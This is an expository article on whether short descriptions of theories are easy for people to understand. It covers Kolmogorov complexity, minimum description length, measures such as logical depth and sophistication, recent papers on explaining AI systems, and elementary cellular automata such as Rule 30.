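# Short description length and human comprehensibility

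## Description length and comprehensibility defined

The description length of a theory is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down in a fixed language. Statisticians and computer scientists use it to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the shorter one. Comprehensibility is how well given readers, after a given amount of study, can answer questions about a theory and its consequences. It is an open question whether shorter theories are more comprehensible, though one might expect them to be because there is less to read. The question matters in practice because if an AI system ranks theories by shortness, people may not understand the ones at the top.

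The answer matters for proposals to build AI that uses explicit theories, meaning theories written out as statements, formulas or code instead of left in the weights of a neural network. One example is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They make human understanding of the system's answers a core safety requirement and expect a preference for compact theories to help meet it.

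### Kolmogorov complexity

A one-line program with a loop can print a string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001 throughout, and the program is far shorter than the string. If the digits instead record 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program that prints them almost certainly contains the whole string and a print command. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses such strings to introduce the idea behind the field, that a regularity in data is something that lets you describe the data in fewer symbols.

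Kolmogorov complexity turns this into a number. Fix a universal computer $U$, that is, one that can run any program that any other computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt:

$$K(x) = \min\{\, \ell(z) : U(z) = x \,\}$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the length of the program $z$ in bits. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A change of programming language shifts $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, and no program can compute $K$ for every string.

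The definition counts only the bits of the program, not the steps it takes or how easily a reader can understand it. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) call an object "simple" if it has at least one short description, but such an object can still look like a mess. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives an example that he credits to L. A. Levin. A ruling party wins thirty elections in a row with 99-point-something per cent of the vote, and in every second election the digit after the point is a digit of π. Thirty arbitrary digits take about 100 bits to write down. Here a program for π supplies half of them, so the description takes about 50 bits plus the fixed length of that program, which is shorter overall if the run of elections is long enough. Someone reading the results in a newspaper would still see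 arbitrary digits. Pseudorandom generators, which computers use in place of dice, are designed to produce this kind of output, which Gács notes has very low complexity and still passes tests of randomness.

### Minimum description length

Nobody can compute $K$ in general, and real data contain noise that no short program will reproduce. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen began to develop in 1978, deals with both problems by restricting the language of description to one in which lengths are computable. It has since grown into what Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, present as a general theory of inductive inference for statistics, machine learning and pattern recognition. In its earliest form the rule is to choose, among the hypotheses $H$ on offer, the one that minimises

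$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits for the model and $L(D \mid H)$ the number of bits for the data given the model. Suppose the data are points on a graph and the hypotheses are polynomials. A straight line costs few bits to state, but then you have to write down large errors for most of the points. For any $n$ points some polynomial of degree $n-1$ passes through all of them and leaves no errors to write down, at the price of $n$ coefficients. The minimum usually lies somewhere between the two.

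A smaller case lets us do the arithmetic in full. Someone wants to send a string of 1,000 bits that contains exactly 100 ones, in no obvious arrangement. Listed outright, it costs 1,000 bits. A two-part code does better:

1. Send the count of ones. It is one of the 1,001 numbers from 0 to 1,000, so it costs $\log_2 1001 \approx 10$ bits.
2. Number all the strings that have this count, in dictionary order, and send the number of the right one. There are $\binom{1000}{100} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{139}$ such strings, so the index costs about 464 bits.

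The total is about 474 bits, less than half the length of the string. The count is the model (one bit in ten is a one), and the index encodes the data given the model. This model is therefore better under MDL than a fair coin model, which needs no count but takes 1,000 bits to encode the data.

A person who wants to know whether the 500th bit is a one can count along the written-out string to the 500th place and look. With the short code, the person has to decode an index of up to 140 digits, one bit at a time. Of all the strings with 100 ones, $\binom{999}{100}$, or nine-tenths, begin with a zero. If the index (counting from zero) is below that number, the first bit is a zero. Otherwise, the first bit is a one, and the person subtracts that number from the index and continues with 99 ones left to place. Finding the 500th bit takes 500 such rounds, on numbers that start at 140 digits and,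 if the ones are spread evenly through the string, are still about 70 digits long at the end.

The first ten bits of the short code give a good summary of the string, "one hundred ones out of a thousand," which is very easy to understand. The other 464 bits are hard to understand, and answering any question about a particular place in the string requires them.

A third code lists the positions of the ones. Each position takes about 10 bits, so with the count in front the total is roughly 1,007 bits, slightly more than the uncompressed string. Yet of the three codes, it is the best for answering most questions a person would ask about the string.

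MDL is designed not to measure any of this. Grünwald writes that the method is "NEVER concerned with actual encodings", only with their lengths. Dictionary order was an arbitrary choice. If the strings were numbered at random instead, the index would still take 464 bits, but the receiver would need a look-up table with $10^{139}$ entries to decode it.

In later versions of MDL, description length depends even less on the length of anything written on a page. Refined MDL, as Grünwald calls it, uses one code for a whole family of hypotheses and adds a complexity term that grows with the family's flexibility, roughly the number of distinguishable data patterns it can fit. Two formulas that look equally short can therefore differ in complexity. Psychologists have used both $y = ax^b$ (Stevens's law) and $y = a\ln(x+b)$ (Fechner's law) to relate, for example, the intensity of a light to how bright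 it seems. Each has two adjustable numbers. Yet when Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated noisy samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both formulas, Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of the trials. Refined MDL counts Stevens's law as much more complex than Fechner's.

### The length-based prior

In Bayesian reasoning, description length can set a theory's starting probability. A theory whose description takes $L$ bits gets the weight $2^{-L}$, so every extra bit halves it. As long as no complete description is also the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most one, which allows them to serve as probabilities. With Kolmogorov complexity as the measure of length, the weight becomes $2^{-K(x)}$, and Grünwald and Vitányi call the result "a rigorous form of Occam's razor".

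The preference is strong, but data can overturn it. Suppose theory A takes 200 bits to describe and theory B takes 230. Before any data, A has $2^{30}$ times the weight of B, about a billion to one. If B gives each observation twice the probability that A does, the two theories have equal weight after thirty observations, and B has more weight after that.

This is closely related to the two-part code. Bayes's rule ranks theories by prior times likelihood, which here is $2^{-L(H)} P(D \mid H)$. The negative base-2 logarithm of this product is $L(H) - \log_2 P(D \mid H)$. The second term is the length of the data in the code best suited to $H$, so the theory with the highest posterior probability also has the shortest two-part description.

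The two traditions disagree about what the preference means. For Grünwald, choosing simple models when data are scarce is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false, and he rejects the charge that MDL assumes simple models are more likely to be true. A length-based prior, taken at face value, does make that assumption. Both traditions count only bits, so a textbook formula and a confusing set of nested exceptions get the same weight if each takes 200 bits.

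### What a reader can do with a theory

No formula for comprehensibility leaves out the reader. Researchers can assess it by giving people a theory to study and seeing what they can do with it. The leap year rule is an example of such a theory: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400.

Someone who can follow the rule by hand can work out that 1900 was not a leap year. Predicting the rule's output takes a little more, such as seeing that there are 24 leap years from 2001 to 2100 without checking every year. A reader who can answer what-if questions can work out that the calendar would lose one leap day every four centuries without the clause about 400. To explain why the rule works, a reader needs a fact from outside it: the solar year lasts about 365.2422 days, close to the rule's average of 365.2425. A reader who can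 find errors will notice that a copy with 200 in place of 400 wrongly makes 1800 a leap year.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A clerk can apply the leap-year rule for a whole career without having heard of the solar year, and an astronomer who knows why the rule exists may still mistake 1900 for a leap year. The claim that "people understand this theory" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people and what they can do.

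The most exact definition in use comes from research on programs that learn logical rules. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, took as their model the comprehension tests that schools give to children: a passage of text, then questions, some of which the child can answer only by inference. They put a logic program in place of the passage. One of their programs has these rules:

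- X is *p* of Y if X is *p1* of some Z, and that Z is *p1* of Y.
- X is *p1* of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is *p1* of Y if X is the mother of Y.

The comprehensibility of a program for a population is the mean accuracy with which people from that population can use the program to classify new, randomly drawn cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. For example, if the program defines *p*, which means grandparent, they might have to decide whether John is *p* of Harry, given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. The correct answer is yes.

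On this definition, a program's comprehensibility is relative to a group of people, so it has one score among computer science students and another among retired nurses. The condition "without further sight" makes the score depend partly on memory, which probably gives short programs some built-in advantage. The score measures whether people can follow a rule and predict its output, which is only part of what the leap-year example brought out. A person could get full marks without knowing why the rule holds, or whether it is the rule its author meant to write.

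Muggleton and colleagues measure length separately. They define a program's textual complexity as the total number of occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in it. The grandparent program above scores 21. Without the helper *p1*, it needs four rules, one for each combination of father and mother, and scores 36. The great-grandparent program scores 24 with the helper and 96 without. The "ancestor" program shows why they kept the two measures apart. It scores only 27 with the helper because its definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). Relying on earlier work, they class it as low in textual complexity but high in cognitive complexity. One of the hypotheses they tested with human participants was that a shorter version of the same program is easier to understand.

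### Four properties that "simple" runs together

Much of the confusion about short theories comes from people using the word "simple" for at least four different properties. Something can easily have one and lack another.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | It takes few bits to write down | The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but perfect play is not cheap to run |
| Cheap to run | An answer takes few steps and little working memory | A trained neural network labels a photograph in a fraction of a second, but its weights are not comprehensible |
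| Comprehensible | Given readers, after given study, can answer questions about it | A national railway timetable serves any traveller who can read it, but it is not short |
| Checkable | A machine can confirm a stated property, whether or not any person understands why it holds | A program can confirm that the 474-bit code unpacks to the right string, but the code is not comprehensible |

The Go example comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which uses it to illustrate how much smaller a description of the world can be than the machinery for answering questions about it. The paper's more practical example is physics. It calls the equations simple "in the sense of requiring very few bits to state", but exact predictions about a molecule are computationally out of reach, so chemists work with approximations.

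Go also shows that whether a description is comprehensible can depend on the question a reader has to answer. A beginner who has studied the rules for an afternoon can tell whether a move is legal. But the page of rules doesn't help the beginner, or even the strongest professional, find the best opening move under perfect play, because working it out from the rules would take too much computation.

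Checking a result is different from understanding it, though the two are easy to confuse because both can give people grounds for confidence. A check confirms only the stated property. For example, the program that unpacks the 474-bit code can confirm that the result matches the original string bit for bit, but the check would still pass if the original contained a mistake.

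## What the mathematics of shortest descriptions proves

Several theorems about Kolmogorov complexity bear on whether short theories are easy to understand. None of them is about readers, so applying them to human comprehension always requires a further argument.

### Changing the language

The length of a theory depends on the language someone writes it in. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If $U$ and $V$ are universal computers, then for every string $x$

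$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of a program that makes $U$ emulate $V$. To prove it, take the shortest program for $x$ on $V$ and put the emulator in front of it. The result prints $x$ on $U$, and the shortest program on $U$ can't be longer than that. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives a bound in the other direction, with a different constant. Neither constant depends on $x$, so for strings of a billion bits the choice of computer hardly matters.

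The theories that people read are much shorter than an emulator for a programming language. A law of physics might take 200 bits, while an emulator for a language like Python takes many thousands. The invariance theorem therefore allows a change of language to alter the law's length by far more than 200 bits. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (Grassberger, 2012) gives the extreme case. For any string, someone can build a computer that prints it on the input 0 and on which all other programs begin with 1. On a computer built this way for *Hamlet*, the play has a complexity of one bit. The theorem still holds, because an emulator of this computer for an ordinary machine has to contain *Hamlet*.

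A length-based prior makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, theory A takes 200 bits and theory B takes 230, so A starts with a billion times the weight of B. A second language might have a built-in word for a concept that B uses often, which shortens B to 170 bits and leaves A at 200. B then has a billion times the weight of A, without any new observations. Enough data will overcome any constant, but the theorem does not imply that the constant is small for the languages people use.

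People always have some prior knowledge, so conditional complexity suits them better. $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ given $y$ as input. If $y$ is what a reader already knows, $K(x \mid y)$ measures only what the reader still has to learn. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Kolmogorov, who wanted a measure that would apply to "the translation of a novel into another language relative to the original".

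Einstein's field equations fit on half a line, $\mathbf{G} = 8\pi\kappa\mathbf{T}$, and Standish (2008), in *Concept and Definition of Complexity*, calls them "really quite simple". They are short for someone who knows what the tensor $\mathbf{G}$ is. Anyone else needs pages of definitions first, and for that reader those pages are part of the theory. Standish concludes more generally that two observers can agree on how complex something is only if they agree on how to interpret it.

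Conditional complexity accounts well for background knowledge, but it models the reader as a computer with unlimited time. Let $y$ be the rules of Go and $x$ a table of the best reply to every position. The table would have about $10^{170}$ entries, yet a short program can compute it from the rules by searching through all possible games. $K(x \mid y)$ is therefore at most the length of that program, so by this measure someone who knows the rules of Go has almost nothing left to learn about the game.

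### Why nobody can certify a shortest description

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$, and the proof is short. The statistician Cosma Shalizi retells it in his online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) and credits it to Nohre. Suppose a program $P$ could compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. Then we could write a program $V$ that goes through all strings in order of length, uses $P$ to find the complexity of each, and prints the first string whose complexity is greater than the length of $V$. ($V$ has to contain its own length as a number, but that takes few bits.) Since $V$ prints this string, the string's complexity is at most the length of $V$, which is a contradiction, so $P$ can't exist. Shalizi adds that a stronger version of the result rules out programs that only approximate $K$.

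Anyone can prove that a description is not the shortest by writing a shorter one. Proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and for some of these no one can tell whether they will ever stop running. People can sometimes work this out case by case for very small programs, but there is no general method.

In practice people restrict the method of compression, as in MDL, and look for the shortest description it allows. Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel's method, which Grassberger describes, cuts a string into words, each the shortest that has not yet occurred. The string 110101001 becomes 1, 10, 101, 0, 01. Every word is an earlier word (or nothing) plus one digit, so the sender transmits the number of the earlier word and the new digit. This works well on strings with many repetitions. A short program can generate the digits of π, but this method should barely compress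 them because, as Grassberger notes, they look completely random by any statistical criterion.

In general, a system said to prefer the shortest theory can only choose the shortest one it has found. A different search might find a shorter theory, which might be easier or harder to read.

### Shortest programs have no redundancy

Let $p$ be the shortest program for some string. If a pattern in $p$ let a much shorter program $q$ print $p$, then "run $q$, then run whatever it prints" would also be a program for the string. Its length would be that of $q$ plus a constant for the instruction, making it shorter than $p$, which contradicts the assumption that $p$ is the shortest. Therefore nobody can compress a shortest program by more than a constant, and a long one has the statistics of coin tosses.

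Removing redundancy is bad for readers because they use it to catch errors. Suppose someone writes out a 1,000-bit string with exactly 100 ones and puts the count of ones in front. If a copyist gets one bit of the string wrong, it will have 99 or 101 ones, and the reader can see that the count doesn't match. The compressed version instead gives the string's index in a list of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones. If the copyist gets one bit of the index wrong, the new index may run past the end of the list, which would reveal the error. Otherwise it unpacks to another string with exactly 100 ones, arranged differently from some point on, and the reader can't tell that anything is wrong.

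Redundancy can also expose errors in rules stated in words. Someone who explains the leap-year rule might add that 1800 was not a leap year. A shortest description would leave this out because it follows from the rule, but it would alert a reader whose copy has 200 in place of 400. Readers also use redundancy to see how a text hangs together. Standish points out that a random string looks to people like a jumble of letters, much like any other random string. Shortest programs look random too, so the one for a large theory of biology would look like the one for a large theory of economics.

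A preference for short descriptions also removes a lot of redundancy that is useless to readers, such as boilerplate they have to skip. The theorem holds only up to a constant, which could be as large as a 200-bit formula, so it implies nothing about formulas that short. A short law in familiar notation can therefore look meaningful. The problem arises with theories that are still long when compressed as far as possible.

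### Measures that add time or structure

A string of coin tosses contains nothing to understand, yet it has about the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for its length, which is why Shalizi does not think Kolmogorov complexity is a very useful measure of complexity. Several other measures are meant to improve on it, either by adding running time or by counting only the part of the description that captures a pattern.

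*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses a version of Charles Bennett's logical depth in which the depth of $x$ is the running time of the fastest program for $x$ among those at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest. Without the margin $c$, the shortest program would determine the depth, even if a program one bit longer ran far faster.

Leonid Levin's Kt adds time to length:

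$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) \,\}$$

where $t(p)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Unlike $K$, it is computable, because there are only finitely many combinations of program and running time to try.

The definition of sophistication splits a description of $x$ into a program $p$, which must give an output for every input, and its input data $d$. Sophistication is the length of the shortest $p$ among the splits whose total length is within $c$ bits of $K(x)$. The program is meant to hold the regularities of $x$, and the data its accidental details. Effective complexity, proposed by Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, is similar but uses a probability distribution instead of a program. It is the length of the shortest description of a distribution from which $x$ would be a typical draw, provided that this length plus the distribution's entropy is close to $K(x)$.

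The table gives rough values of each for three strings of a million bits, leaving out constants that depend on the computer. The symbol $a$ stands for the length of a program that computes π to any number of digits.

| Measure | A million zeros | A million coin tosses | The first million bits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | 20 bits | 1,000,000 bits | $a$ + 20 bits |
| Logical depth | $10^6$ steps | $10^6$ steps | $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ steps |
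| Kt | 40 | 1,000,020 | $a$ + 53 to $a$ + 60 |
| Sophistication | close to 0 | close to 0 | at most $a$ |
| Effective complexity | at most 20 bits | at most 20 bits | at most $a$ + 20 bits |

The 20 bits encode the length of the string, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$. For the zeros and the coin tosses, the program takes little longer to run than it takes to print a million symbols. For π, a simple program needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ digits, or $10^{12}$ steps for a million digits. The fastest known methods take perhaps $10^{10}$ steps but need a longer program. The coin tosses have almost no sophistication because the program can be "print the data", with all million bits counted as data.

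Sources disagree about whether π is deep. The survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* calls it deep and random or periodic data shallow, while Antunes and colleagues class all efficiently computable strings as not deep, which would include π. They differ because π takes ten thousand to a million times as many steps to compute as a row of zeros, but far fewer than the strings that interest theorists. Antunes and colleagues' example is a string that records, for every program shorter than $n$ bits, whether it ever halts. It has $2^n - 1$ bits but a complexity of only about $n$, because it can be reconstructed from the number of programs that halt. To do this, a computer runs all of the programs until that many have stopped, which takes a time that grows faster than any computable function of $n$.

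Of the four measures, logical depth comes closest to a difficulty that readers have. Standish compares an almanac of tide tables with Newton's equations for the Earth, Moon and Sun. He treats the two as containing the same information, but a sailor can look up the next high tide in the almanac, while working it out from the equations with pencil and paper would take far too long. The almanac is deep because it stores the results of a great deal of calculation. The equations are short, but a reader has to do that calculation to use them. Standish argues that the two are not equivalent for an observer who will spend only five minutes on the problem.

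Kt also counts running time, but each doubling of it adds only as much to the score as one more bit of program length. A program that is 20 bits shorter than another but takes a million times longer to run therefore gets about the same score. This weighting may be reasonable for a computer searching through programs, but a person would happily read a few more symbols to reduce a year's work to a minute's.

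Sophistication looks like the most promising measure of how much there is to understand in something, but it has two problems. The first is that almost everything gets a low score. An interpreter can take any other program as data and run it up to some enormous time limit. It always gives an output, so it is allowed as $p$. Once the margin $c$ is large enough to cover the interpreter's length, every string with a shortest program that finishes within the limit has a sophistication no higher than that length. This includes the digits of π and anything that could be predicted from a physics textbook in a feasible time.

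The second problem is that sophistication is unstable. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some strings a small change in $c$ changes the sophistication by three-quarters of the string's length, so a string has a curve of values rather than a single one. They also prove that sophistication, which is measured in bits, nearly coincides with logical depth, which is measured in steps, once depth is converted into the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long. But this result concerns strings like the record of halping programs, which are unlikely to appear in a theory anyone has to read.

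### Legg's theorem about predictors

Ray Solomonoff used the length-based prior to define a method that learns to predict any computable sequence. The definition takes a few lines, but the method is not computable. In 2006 Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable method could be equally elegant and still powerful.

A predictor here is a program that reads the start of a binary sequence and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$.

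For any predictor $p$, the proof constructs a binary sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one $p$ predicts from the digits before it, so $p$ gets every digit wrong. The program that generates the sequence consists of $p$ and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than $p$. If $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, this one must have a complexity above $n$, and therefore $p$ must have a complexity of about $n$ or more. The result also holds for predictors that give probabilities, because the generator can always write the digit to which $p$ assigns the lower probability. Legg also shows that the result holds for measures of complexity that include running time, as long as inverting a single bit takes little computation.

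The bound is nearly exact. Of the programs with at most $n$ bits, $h$ generate infinite sequences. Legg builds a predictor that stores $h$. At each step it runs all of these programs in parallel until $h$ of them have produced enough digits, picks one whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts that program's next digit. Storing $h$ takes about $n$ bits, plus a term that grows like $\log n$, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

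The second construction suggests that powerful predictors don't have to be incomprehensible. A reader can follow how this predictor works from a few sentences. Nearly all of its complexity is in the number $h$, which nobody can compute in general and from which a reader would learn nothing even if they had it. So a program with a simple design can still be complex because it contains a large amount of unexplained data.

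The theorem also covers only predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complex its beginning. Similarly, a predictor that learns only the sequences that occur in nature might be much simpler than one that learns every sequence up to the same complexity. Finally, the theorem is about the complexity of the learner, and a very complex learner can still write short theories. For example, physicists have complex brains but can write Einstein's field equation as $\mathbf{G} = 8\pi\kappa\mathbf{T}$.

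Legg also argues that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical study of prediction algorithms is limited by Gödel incompleteness, the existence of truths that a given formal system cannot prove. If he is right, some predictors are powerful but nobody working within that system can prove that they are.

### Understanding as compression

The results so far mostly count against a link between description length and comprehensibility, but a serious opposing view holds that understanding something is the same as compressing it. Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory, has made a slogan of this view, that comprehension is compression. On his account, a scientific theory is a program that computes observations, and the smaller the program, the better one understands what it computes. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who remarked that a curve can be drawn through any scatter of ink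 spots, so a law means something only if it is simpler than the spots. *Understanding as Compression* (2019), by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, defends a more careful version, in which understanding something means having compressed information about it in a form that is useful to the mind. The person holds a small kernel and can generate from it whatever information they need.

The view explains why there is nothing to understand in a list of coin tosses, and why a student who knows the rule for multiplying understands more than one who has memorised a table of products. It also explains why understanding helps with new cases. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-20}$ programs shorter than $n - 20$ bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. Someone who finds such a saving in a language fixed in advance has very probably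 found a real regularity, which is likely to continue. A theory as long as the data is no evidence of a regularity, because there is one for every possible set of data.

The obvious objection is that a short description can take too much computation to use. The rules of Go compress every fact about perfect play, but a beginner who knows them still plays badly. Chaitin's bare definition provides no good answer to this. Wilkenfeld's version does, because it doesn't count a kernel that its owner can't use to generate the needed information. Similarly, under Wilkenfeld's version, someone who memorises a compressed file of a textbook bit by bit doesn't understand the subject, because they have the kernel but can't unpack it.

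These replies save the view by adding a condition about what the person can do with the kernel. With that condition, the number of bits no longer determines which of two theories someone understands better, because a longer kernel may be far easier to use.

Another objection is that understanding often means knowing more. Someone who knows the length of the solar year understands the leap-year rule better than someone who knows only the rule, but also has more to remember. A defender can answer that compression should be measured over everything a person knows. The length of the solar year also helps explain the dates of the equinoxes and the drift of older calendars, so one added fact may replace many. This answer seems partly right and makes the view more plausible, but it also moves the view further from any claim about individual theories, because a theory can make a person's whole body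 of knowledge more compact without being short itself.

People probably have to compress a large body of facts to understand it, because they could not hold it in mind otherwise. It doesn't follow that compressing a theory further makes it easier to understand, and the theorem about redundancy suggests that the last stages of compression make large theories harder to understand.

### A claimed impossibility and a definition of algorithms

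Two papers from 2026 apply this mathematics to the explanation of AI systems. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) claim that four things cannot all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, an explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour, and people can interpret that explanation. They don't define interpretability, but assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and say explicitly that shortness is not sufficient. So if no faithful explanation is short, none is interpretable.

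Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the AI gives output $y$ on input $x$. An explanation $e$ counts as completely faithful if a fixed program can recover these probabilities from it to any desired precision. Suzuki and Wang prove that

$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L|e| + 2\log(L|e| + 1) \ge C(y \mid x) + c$$

where $|e|$ is the number of characters in the explanation, $L$ is the largest number of bits that a character takes, $C(y \mid x)$ is a variant of conditional complexity, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the AI. The first term is small when the AI gives high probability to the correct output. The proof uses a two-part code like that of MDL, with the explanation as the model. From the explanation, a program can work out the AI's probabilities, and with those probabilities a standard code writes $y$ in about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ bits. Explanation and code together make a program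 that prints $y$ from $x$, so their joint length can't be much below $C(y \mid x)$. If the environment is complex and the AI good, the explanation has to be long.

To show that length matters, Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's weights are a completely faithful explanation of it. The weights of a small language model with 7 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, total 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night at the average speed for English, 238 words a minute, would read about 4 billion bits a year and need about fourteen years to finish the weights.

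The inequality is correct, but it supports a weaker claim than the headline. $C(y \mid x)$ is never much greater than the length of $y$, because a program can contain the output and print it. For a 500-word answer, the inequality therefore can't require an explanation much longer than 500 words, which takes a few minutes to read. Treating a long list of questions as one input and the list of answers as one output would give a stronger bound, because a single explanation would then have to cover all of them.

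Even so, the result depends on the environment having no short description. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their impossibility result would not be a problem if someone wrote a short program that captured the true relation between inputs and outputs. They think this is unlikely because computers generated text so poorly before large language models, but they call this view a hypothesis and say that numerical computation can't confirm it.

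Their premise that an excessively long explanation is never interpretable is also open to question. They consider the objection that a long text can be regular, such as 01 repeated a million times, and answer that such a text has a short equivalent. That is correct, but it doesn't cover texts that are long, irregular and well organised. A national railway timetable has no short equivalent, yet travellers use it by reading the few lines they need. If people could use explanations of AI systems in the same way, the whole explanation would not need to be short.

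Suzuki and Wang acknowledge two other limits. Their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, not those that capture nearly all of a system's behaviour, and they leave out running time. They advise giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, asks what makes something an algorithm and not just a program. He represents an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows stand for operations on data. A program implements the algorithm if it carries out each operation in some way. One version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and another takes the remainder after division. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, since repeated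 subtraction is one way to get a remainder. The reverse is false, because a program might find the remainder another way.

On this definition, the full list of matrices in a neural network would also be an algorithm. Seiller finds this unsatisfactory because he thinks algorithms should give people succinct and intelligible descriptions. He therefore says that a program of size $n$ has a succinct algorithm if it implements one of size at most $f(n)$, where $f(n)/n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. He then states that the proportion of programs of size $n$ with a succinct algorithm also tends to zero. The reason is the same kind of counting as before, since there are far fewer short algorithms than long programs. He concludes that we should not expect a neural network with generic parameters to have a succinct algorithm, and that a network that does have one is explainable in a strong sense.

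The counting argument works only if a fixed procedure turns each algorithm into one program. Seiller mentions such a procedure but leaves it out of the definition. Without it, a graph with a single arrow labelled "do the whole task" would be a very short algorithm that every program for the task implements, yet it would be useless as an explanation. Seiller's condition, like Kolmogorov complexity, limits only size, so an algorithm can satisfy it even if no reader understands it.

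The programs people care about also differ from most programs. Most long programs are close to random strings, whereas a network that has learned to add numbers or translate French got its parameters from training on structured data. We therefore can't infer much about trained networks from the proportion of all programs that have succinct algorithms. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks contain such algorithms. He suggests that if they do, it should be possible to describe the structure from the training data, whatever kind of model is trained on it.

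## Small rules whose behaviour is hard to understand

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, step after step, by a single rule. In the elementary kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so a table with eight entries is a complete description of the rule. Stephen Wolfram, who began studying these systems in the early 1980s, numbers each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number. Here are two of them:

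| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the 256 elementary rules takes eight bits in this language, including Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 at the first step. Description length therefore can't separate the rules people can predict from the ones they can't.

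### Rule 30

Start Rule 30 from a single 1 with 0s on both sides. The cell to the left of the 1 is at the centre of the pattern 001, so it becomes 1. The original cell is at the centre of 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right is at the centre of 100 and becomes 1. The second row is therefore 111. Its middle cell is at the centre of 111, so it becomes 0 in the third row. The first six rows are:

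```
. . . . . 1 . . . . .
. . . . 1 1 1 . . . .
. . . 1 1 0 0 1 . . .
. . 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 . .
. 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 .
1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

A child could follow Rule 30 by hand on squared paper, so it passes the first test of comprehensibility, but it fails the test of predicting the output without working through every step. The centre column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the only known way to find its thousandth digit is to fill in hundreds of thousands of cells.

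Readers do no better at predicting how a change to the table would affect the pattern. Changing the output for 010 from 1 to 0 gives Rule 26, which starts from a single 1 and produces the rows 1, 101, 10001, 1010101 and so on, forming nested triangles. The 1s in each row fall on alternate cells, so they never touch. The table entries that still matter treat left and right alike, so the pattern stays symmetric and the centre column is 0 from the second row on. This is easy to see after drawing a few rows, but hard to guess from the tables. The table also has no redundancy, so a reader can't spot a miscopied bit.

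In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the $n$th digit takes at least on the order of $n$ steps. Nobody has proved an answer to any of them, though the first billion digits contain no period and include 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros.

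Mathematicians do know some things about Rule 30, mostly thanks to a formula for the table:

$$\text{new} = \text{left} \oplus (\text{centre} \lor \text{right})$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", and $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The formula also lets you work out a cell's left neighbour from the cell, its right neighbour and its next value. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. Erica Jen used this in 1986 to prove that no two columns can both become periodic, because the pattern to their left would then be periodic too, which the starting row rules out.

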